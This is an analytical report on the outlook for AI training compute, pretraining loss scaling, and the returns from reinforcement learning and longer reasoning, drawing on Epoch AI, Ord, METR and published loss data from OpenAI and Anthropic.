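The only other public evidence is indirect. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Much larger training runs could have caused this, but so could better methods or data.

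### How chips, prices and duration multiply

The compute of a training run is a product:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × duration

The yearly growth factor for training compute is the growth factor for spending multiplied by the growth factor for performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. The product is about 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly trend in training compute.

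The cost of a training run already accounts for its length, because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. According to Epoch AI, frontier training runs have grown about 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020. Dividing the 3.5-fold yearly growth in cost by 1.4 gives 2.5-fold yearly growth in the value of the hardware a run uses at one time. The table shows how total growth changes as individual factors slow down.

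| Case | Hardware value | Performance per dollar | Duration | Training compute per year | Years to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 2.5× | 1.49× | 1.4× | 5.2× | 2.8 |
| Runs stop getting longer | 2.5× | 1.49× | 1× | 3.7× | 3.5 |
| Spending growth also slows to 70% a year | 1.7× | 1.49× | 1× | 2.5× | 5.0 |
| Spending stays flat | 1× | 1.49× | 1× | 1.5× | 11.5 |

The 70% in the third row is the rate at which the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending. The figures in the table are approximate. The estimate for performance per dollar covers only the years since 2023, and Epoch AI's analysis of run lengths uses 1.35 instead of 1.49, which would lower the first row to 4.7. Based on these figures, compute could still keep growing without any increase in spending, but far more slowly.

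### The limit on run length

A training run can become too long to be worthwhile because chips and methods improve while it runs. A competitor that starts later can use the improved chips and methods and may still finish at the same time.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts training L years before it. A longer run provides more computing time but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the run's effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

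Given the uncertainty about both rates, the 90% interval for the best length of a training run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the limit, to 5.7 months if algorithms improved 6-fold a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

In the table above, growth falls from 5.2-fold to 3.7-fold a year once runs stop getting longer. The effect could be somewhat larger. Epoch AI attributes about a third of scaling since 2018 to longer training, and removing a third of fivefold annual growth on a logarithmic scale leaves 2.9-fold. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, by building clusters faster or by spreading one run across several sites. They can also keep training an existing model. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic do this,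 in which case a model could accumulate more than nine months of training over several releases.

### Longer construction times

The lead-time argument is that larger investments in hardware take longer to complete. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory investing $30 million to $1 billion waits about half a year for its chips. An investment of $10 billion to $30 billion requires a very large data centre and new power plants, which take two to three years to build. At around $30 billion, chip factories also need major upgrades. These take about two years, since ASML, which supplies much of the equipment, needs 12 to 18 months just to deliver it. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories.

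If investors wait for returns at each step, the delays accumulate. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. Extrapolating this growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but adjusting for lead times moves the date to about 2035. Epoch AI thought training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years.

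So far, spending has not slowed as this analysis expected. By You's estimate, OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI started from. Higher prices may explain part of the increase, since the hourly cost of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026. But physical capacity has also grown fast. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) had found a doubling time of nine months between 2019 and 2025.

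The next record for site capacity may take longer to set. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known site in November 2026, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site passes Colossus 2 by a wide margin before then, the doubling time will lengthen to about 11 months. The lead-time analysis, however, put Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030. Unless the two dates refer to different stages of the project, Meta is building it about two years faster than Epoch AI assumed.

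xAI completed the first Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical. Epoch AI acknowledged that lead times might grow only half as fast as it estimated, but it still expected some slowdown.

### Chip supply

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came into wide use, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI doesn't find the further slowdown statistically significant and notes that it could be a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Supply from other companies has jumped. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

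A laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world's supply if the laboratory takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half in total. The rest ran other companies' language models, recommendation systems and many other kinds of AI.

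That leaves room for a few more years of fast growth. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together hold 20% of the total quadruple their compute every year while the total triples. Their share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and about 80% within five. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it after 3.4 years. Long before that, other buyers would presumably bid up the price of chips, and the laboratories' growth would start to slow. Eventually it could be no faster than the growth of world supply, which corresponds to the third row of the table above.

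In an earlier forecast, Epoch AI estimated that the chips available for training in 2030 would allow a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The range was wide, from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or about 5,000 to 300,000 times GPT-4's compute.

### Power and money

Power limits growth mainly by adding to construction times. The first Colossus used 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 households. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of AI supercomputers had doubled every year, and at that rate the leading site would need about 10 gigawatts by March 2030. The largest US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. More efficient chips help only gradually. In the same data, performance grew about 2.5-fold a year while power use doubled, so performance per watt rose by about a quarter each year.

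Money may become the tighter limit on compute growth. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. If the leading laboratories can't increase their share of the world's chips any further, total spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to grow fourfold a year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

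Observers disagree about how soon money will run short. The Information already describes capital as the primary bottleneck, citing an estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but wrote in August, before AI shares fell sharply that autumn. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling stock, and lenders may become more cautious. But gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so most of the capacity due in 2027 was already under construction when prices fell. A lasting financing shortage would therefore mainly affect models trained in 2028 or later.

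*Slowdown After 2028* gives a similar date for a different reason. It argues that funding can't sustain the current pace of scaling beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's increase in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

For the next generation of models, developers' choices will probably matter more than any of these limits. A quarter of the chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, about five times the total used to train GPT-4.5. Anthropic has voluntarily postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov expects that run to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the estimate for Claude Fable 5.

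## What more pretraining buys

Developers can forecast how far a larger training run will lower a model's pretraining loss, but not how much more capable the model will become. Models with nearly the same loss have differed widely in capability, and in 2026 the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models fell sharply without an equally sharp rise in capability scores.

### The scaling law for loss

A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the size of a training run. A DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann published the best-known version in 2022, after training more than 400 models:

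loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / T^0.28

N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens in the training data. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text because writing is partly unpredictable. Several words could follow "I went to the", and no model can reliably predict which one the writer chose. The term with N is the extra error from having too few parameters to capture every useful pattern. The term with T is the extra error from learning on a limited sample of text. Together these two terms are the reducible loss.

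The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, twice as much as GPT-3. The table shows what the formula gives for larger runs if the developer increases parameters and tokens by the same factor.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 | 6.9 |
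| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 1.865 | 6.5 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.814 | 6.1 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining reducible loss. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072 and the second by 0.051. For the second increase to lower the loss by 0.072 as well, it would have to be 35-fold. Each further reduction of the same size therefore requires multiplying compute by a larger factor, unless methods also improve.

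A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the traditional step between GPT generations, halves the reducible loss. A tenfold increase, which is half as many orders of magnitude, achieves 59% of that reduction.

Developers need more text as well as larger models. Under the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.853, barely lower than the 1.865 from a balanced tenfold increase in compute.

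The exact constants are uncertain and apply only to that study's data and methods. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and found that a tenfold increase in training compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A hundred times the compute lowers perplexity only from 6.9 to 6.1. Perplexity is calculated from the average loss over all tokens, so this small drop can hide large improvements on some of them.

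*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The error for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so 50% gives 0.69 and 25% gives 1.39.

Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase. Suppose only 5% of the tokens in a set of mathematical solutions determine whether the answer is right. If a better model raises its probability for those tokens from 10% to 27%, the error on them falls by 1, but the average error across all tokens falls by only 0.05, about as much as it falls with the second tenfold increase in the table.

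Long tasks can magnify small improvements further. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a task of 100 independent steps 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time.

These examples show that a small fall in loss can produce a large gain, but they don't show when it will. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

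### GPT-4.5 as a natural experiment

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of what more pretraining does by itself, because it used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and had no reasoning training. OpenAI's announcement compared it with GPT-4o, a cheaper May 2024 successor to GPT-4, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Gain in log-odds | o3-mini |
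|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 0.77 | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 1.73 | 87.3% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 0.32 | 61.0% |
| Knowledge questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 0.26 | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on all four tests, and its factual recall also improved markedly. But more pretraining did not make up for the lack of reasoning training in mathematics and coding, where o3-mini was far ahead despite being much cheaper to use.

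The improvement was also hard to notice in conversation. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57 to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question. Karpathy posted five unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 online, and voters preferred GPT-4's in four of them. The poll was informal, but its result was surprising given a tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI charged developers 15 to 30 times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o.

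Whether GPT-4.5 was below trend depends on whether the trend includes improvements in methods. Its gain of 11.4 ECI points over GPT-4 is slightly more than compute alone would predict, since the slopes from Ho and colleagues imply roughly 7 to 11 points for a tenfold increase in compute. But the models came almost two years apart. If methods improved threefold a year, as Epoch AI assumes in its work on training runs, effective compute grew about 86-fold, and GPT-4.5 fell well short of the expected gain of about 18 points.

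Part of the shortfall probably arose because much of the progress in methods was in reasoning, which GPT-4.5 did not use. GPT-4's score is also uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, enough to account for most of the difference.

OpenAI's later loss data suggest that GPT-4.5's pretraining itself worked. According to Mowshowitz, its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 14 months later. The disappointment was therefore mainly that the lower loss improved performance so little on the tasks people cared about.

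### OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from training a good text predictor. On this view, loss directly measures the main source of progress.

OpenAI measured its models' losses on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that OpenAI's losses have since fallen below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are lower than those in the Chinchilla example partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

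Cotra and Denain fitted two connected lines to the data, excluding an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of about 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At the faster rate, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, more than in the nearly four years before it.

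Almost all of the earlier fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5 was the exception, and loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3. The long pause is consistent with how slowly training compute grew for most leading models in those years.

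### What could explain the acceleration

Raschka takes the new data as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of time. Without such a plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in OpenAI's losses came from more compute and how much came from better methods or data. The Chinchilla formula can't separate these effects, because its constants apply to different text and older methods.

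A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In a LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more compute than its earlier pretraining runs had used, so it could have applied two years of ordinary research and scaled up several times within a few months. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a large training run of three or four months. gw considers this the default explanation, though not a certain one, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

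If gw is right, the fast rate will not last, and a forecast that extends it would greatly overestimate the next model's improvement. Loss has fallen by about 0.04 a year on average since GPT-3.5, which is twice the rate before February 2026 but less than a third of the rate since.

The acceleration could also be partly due to how loss is measured. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens, the same total error is divided among fewer tokens, and a loss of 0.91 becomes 0.96 although the model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, GPT-4o and its successors improved more than the flat part of the curve suggests. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so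 this would not explain the break in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledged that the sample was small. Ord also pointed out that recent models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without improving their other predictions as much. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the three were strongly correlated. OpenAI's models may still differ, particularly if the company changed the share of code in its training data around the time of the break.

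### Loss and capability accelerated at different times

Epoch AI dated the acceleration in capability to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when OpenAI's losses were nearly flat. In 2026, OpenAI's losses began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a change in trend at that time.

METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. A model that makes better use of a long chain of thought can score higher even if its pretraining loss has hardly changed. The balance between this skill and pretraining has shifted over time in OpenAI's models, and both capability indexes let models use many tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that received less review than its reports.

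The explanation fits 2023 to 2025 well. It is less complete for 2026, because a sharp fall in loss should still have helped unless progress in using tokens slowed at the same time. Another possibility is that some of the benefit will appear only in later releases, because developers have to adapt reinforcement learning to each new model.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, so the contrast was smaller. This gives gw's explanation some support. If a discovery available to the whole industry had caused the acceleration, both companies should show a similar break. A company that had never fallen behind, however, would have less catching up to do.

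Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses, yet each was more capable than the one before. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ECI score. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The 22-point gain, much of it from reinforcement learning, is almost twice what GPT-4.5 gained over GPT-4 with ten times the pretraining compute.

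Such pairs show that capability can rise without a lower loss, but they may be extreme cases. Ivanov estimated how much capability typically rises without a lower loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula using pretraining loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in the models' ECI scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half (35 to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the open-weight frontier as a whole.

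The remaining half, roughly, comes from lower loss, which results from better data and pretraining methods as well as more compute. The sample is small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. For OpenAI, the share from lower loss must have varied greatly, from almost nothing between GPT-4o and o3 to much more in 2026.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses can't be compared directly, because the companies used different test data and some text is easier to predict than other text. Different tokenizers also change the average per token, as in the example above. Even a shared test set with a correction for tokenizers would favour models whose training data resembled it. For this reason, when Patel and Han trained small models on datasets from different years for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), they compared benchmark scores instead of loss. Ivanov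 gives an extreme example of how loss can mislead, a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could otherwise be arbitrarily capable. Changes in loss within one company's series of models are more informative, if the company measures loss the same way each time.

### Scores a compute budget makes attainable

Developers ultimately care about a model's performance after post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore relate pretraining compute directly to the scores of finished models. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted this curve:

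attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

C is pretraining compute, and σ is the S-shaped function that the ECI also uses. The curve starts at y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L, while a and b set its position and steepness. Zhang and colleagues chose these values so that about 98% of models with a given amount of compute score below the curve. The curve therefore describes what very good post-training can achieve, without being determined by a few outliers.

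The test of whether the curves stay valid used models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, divided into four periods ending in March 2025. Each curve was fitted to one period and tested on the next. If 96% of later models fall below a curve meant to sit above 98% of them, the calibration error is 2 percentage points. The average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute.

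That is a real but modest improvement. Calibration error only counts how many models lie above or below the curve, so it doesn't show how far their scores are from it. On a measure that includes the distance, the curve's error was about a fifth lower than the flat line's.

| Benchmark | Content | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge in many subjects | 56% | stable |
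| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% | stable |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 70% | stable |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 54% | stable |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 83% | some early change |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition mathematics | 54% | steady improvement |

On the four stable benchmarks, newer models rarely beat the limit set by older models with the same pretraining compute, so developers generally needed more compute to score higher. In mathematics, however, later models kept exceeding the old limit, so better post-training could substitute for a larger pretraining run.

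On MMLU-Pro, the models' scores before post-training were already close to the limit attainable after it, which suggests that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge the test requires. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, their scores were far below that limit. A pretrained model with more compute sometimes scored lower than one with less, but the limit after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than its score before post-training does.

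These limits may not hold for current frontier models. A budget of 10²⁴ FLOP is a twentieth of GPT-4's, and the stability tests end just as open-weight reasoning models were becoming common. GPQA counts as stable in this data, yet o3-mini, a much smaller model than GPT-4.5, scored higher on it. Reasoning training has probably raised the attainable score in science too, so the four stable curves are a better guide to the models of 2024 than to the next generation.

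## What reinforcement learning and longer thinking buy

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning account for much of the capability that models have gained without a lower pretraining loss. At first they added very little to the cost of training, but they are no longer cheap, so their contribution to the next jump depends on how much further developers can expand them.

### How a model learns from checkable tasks

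Reasoning models learn mainly from tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a piece of software that has to pass a set of tests. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same problem, each with written reasoning and a final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, made 16 attempts per question, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026).
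2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of above-average attempts becomes more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, weights each attempt by its advantage:

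advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 fail, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model starting from random parameters would hardly ever earn a reward. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model.

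Even a successful attempt teaches the model little for the compute it takes. The model may write thousands of tokens and get a single number as feedback, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction for every token. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

### Why longer reasoning raises scores

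Reinforcement learning makes models more likely to check a step or try a second method, because attempts that do so tend to be right more often. This lengthens responses, even though the reward usually doesn't depend on length. R1-Zero's accuracy and response length rose together during training.

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a longer answer gives it more computation in total and lets it build on intermediate results it has already written. A simpler way to use more inference compute is to sample many answers and take the most common one. This raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the score stopped improving before 100 samples.

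OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart in which 100 times as much inference compute raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. That is a gain of 2.77 in log-odds, or 1.39 for each tenfold increase in compute. Ord found similar slopes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for several OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, though some other combinations of model and test levelled off earlier.

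Ord also tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the non-reasoning model that Anthropic probably developed it from. The reasoning model was somewhat better at the same number of tokens, but most of its advantage came from being able to make good use of about 30 times as many.

### The tenfold saving in pretraining

Epoch AI illustrated its estimate of a tenfold saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the new post-training methods would give the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million.

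From there, a developer could overtake the older model cheaply. Epoch AI judged that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In the example, tripling post-training compute costs an extra $4 million, compared with $40 million for pretraining. A $26 million model would then be clearly better than the $202 million one, which is how GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

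The factor of ten varies between benchmarks and is probably much smaller for tests of knowledge. The example also leaves out the experiments needed to develop the new methods and the cost of generating longer answers once people use the model.

### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

The table shows post-training compute growing at the rate Epoch AI cited, tenfold every four months, starting from about 1% of pretraining compute. Pretraining compute stays at 100 units.

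| Month | Reinforcement learning | Total | Growth of total in four months | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | – | 1% |
| 4 | 10 | 110 | 1.09× | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 1.8× | 50% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5× | 91% |
| 16 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2× | 99% |

The first hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute only doubles total training compute. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and after that the total grows almost in proportion to reinforcement learning compute. Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning would not help for long either, because once reinforcement learning uses half the total, its share can at most double.

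Compute for reinforcement learning can then grow only about as fast as total training compute. Its earlier growth, tenfold every four months, equals three orders of magnitude a year. Fivefold growth a year, the trend for the largest training runs, equals 0.7 orders of magnitude, and 2.5-fold growth equals 0.4. If each order of magnitude keeps bringing the same gain, the yearly contribution of reinforcement learning falls to less than a quarter of its earlier level with fivefold growth and to about an eighth with 2.5-fold growth.

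If the count starts at the release of o1 in September 2024, the table implies that the shares became equal in May 2025. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 that July suggested the company had reached this point. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close but had not quite reached it.

The total compute of later models also shows that the fast growth in reinforcement learning compute is over. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP including reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted. Even if all of it went to reinforcement learning, that would be less than 500 times the starting amount of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is one percent of GPT-4's training compute. At tenfold growth every four months, a 500-fold increase takes less than eleven months. The fast growth must therefore have ended by early 2026 for these models, even if Anthropic began half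 a year after OpenAI.

Epoch AI suspects that the work of building training tasks, called environments, also limited growth. Anthropic now has several thousand environments. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents with Anthropic's models.

The top ECI score was above its trend in November 2026, so capability has not slowed as the argument would suggest. Better pretraining may have made up the difference, because the losses of OpenAI's models began to fall faster that year. But the history of individual companies also fits poorly with a gain that soon runs out. In late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong argued that the acceleration happened once at each company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each then continued along a fairly straight line, as far as the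 sparse data show. If so, neither company should expect a second doubling from the same source. However, OpenAI's faster rate has lasted about two years, much longer than the eight months of easy growth in the table, so something besides the growing share of reinforcement learning must have sustained it.

### Ord's estimate of the price

More reinforcement learning may improve models only a little, even if developers have the compute for it. In OpenAI's second o1 chart, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%. That is a gain of about 0.69 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, half the gain from inference compute. At these rates, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute or 100 times as much inference compute.

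Ord checked this against OpenAI's later models. On another version of AIME, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning across o1 and then o3 raised scores from about 26% to 88%, a slightly steeper slope. With about ten times o1's reinforcement learning, o3 could match o1's scores using a third of the tokens, as the estimate predicts. GPT-5 needed a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks. That would fit another tenfold increase, but it is weak evidence for the estimate because OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

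To compare this with a traditional GPT generation, Ord used two earlier studies in which increasing training compute 100-fold had about the same effect as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. Two orders of magnitude of pretraining then equal three of inference and six of reinforcement learning, so one GPT-sized jump would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A later analysis, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of inference compute instead of 1.5, which lowers the required increase only to about 400,000-fold.

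Ord starts from a much smaller base than 1% and estimates that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold by November 2025, while at most doubling their training costs. Another millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would require replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five 200,000-chip data centres and using five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected a further 10- or 100-fold increase to bring perhaps another jump or two in reasoning, after which gains would no longer be cheap.

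### Weak points in the estimate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more inference often improves performance more than extra reinforcement learning does on tasks a model can already solve. But it objects that Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on charts without absolute numbers, and that better methods can change those slopes. In one comparison, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it was such a small part of the budget.

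The estimate is extremely sensitive to this slope. If the slope doubled, a GPT-sized jump would require scaling up reinforcement learning by 1,000-fold rather than a millionfold, which would still be expensive but no longer absurd.

Capability scores also suggest a better return than Ord's exchange rates predict. According to 凤凰网, o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability scale and o3 scored 149, a gain of 6.5 points with about ten times the reinforcement learning. By Ord's rates, that increase is equivalent to a third of an order of magnitude of pretraining, which should add only about 3 points. But o3 probably had other improvements too, so 6.5 points is best treated as an upper limit on the gain from the extra compute.

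A single exchange rate also leaves out new abilities. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has let models complete tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference. Since o3, developers have put much of their effort into extending reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and coding. A curve of AIME scores can't show the results of that work because AIME tests only mathematics.

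### What scaling experiments have found

Public experiments now make it possible to measure the returns directly, though on small models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the expected reward on unseen tasks with an S-shaped curve:

reward = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the reward before training, and A is the reward ceiling. M is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, ten times M produces 91% of the possible gain and 100 times M produces 99%, so the second tenfold increase adds only about 8 percentage points.

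A curve fitted to the early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour reinforcement learning run closely predicted the rest. On H100 chips at 30% of peak speed, that run would be about 10²³ FLOP, or half a percent of GPT-4's training compute. Different methods had different performance ceilings, and some that looked better with little compute did worse with more. These ceilings apply to a fixed model and set of tasks, so they don't rule out further gains from a stronger base model or harder problems.

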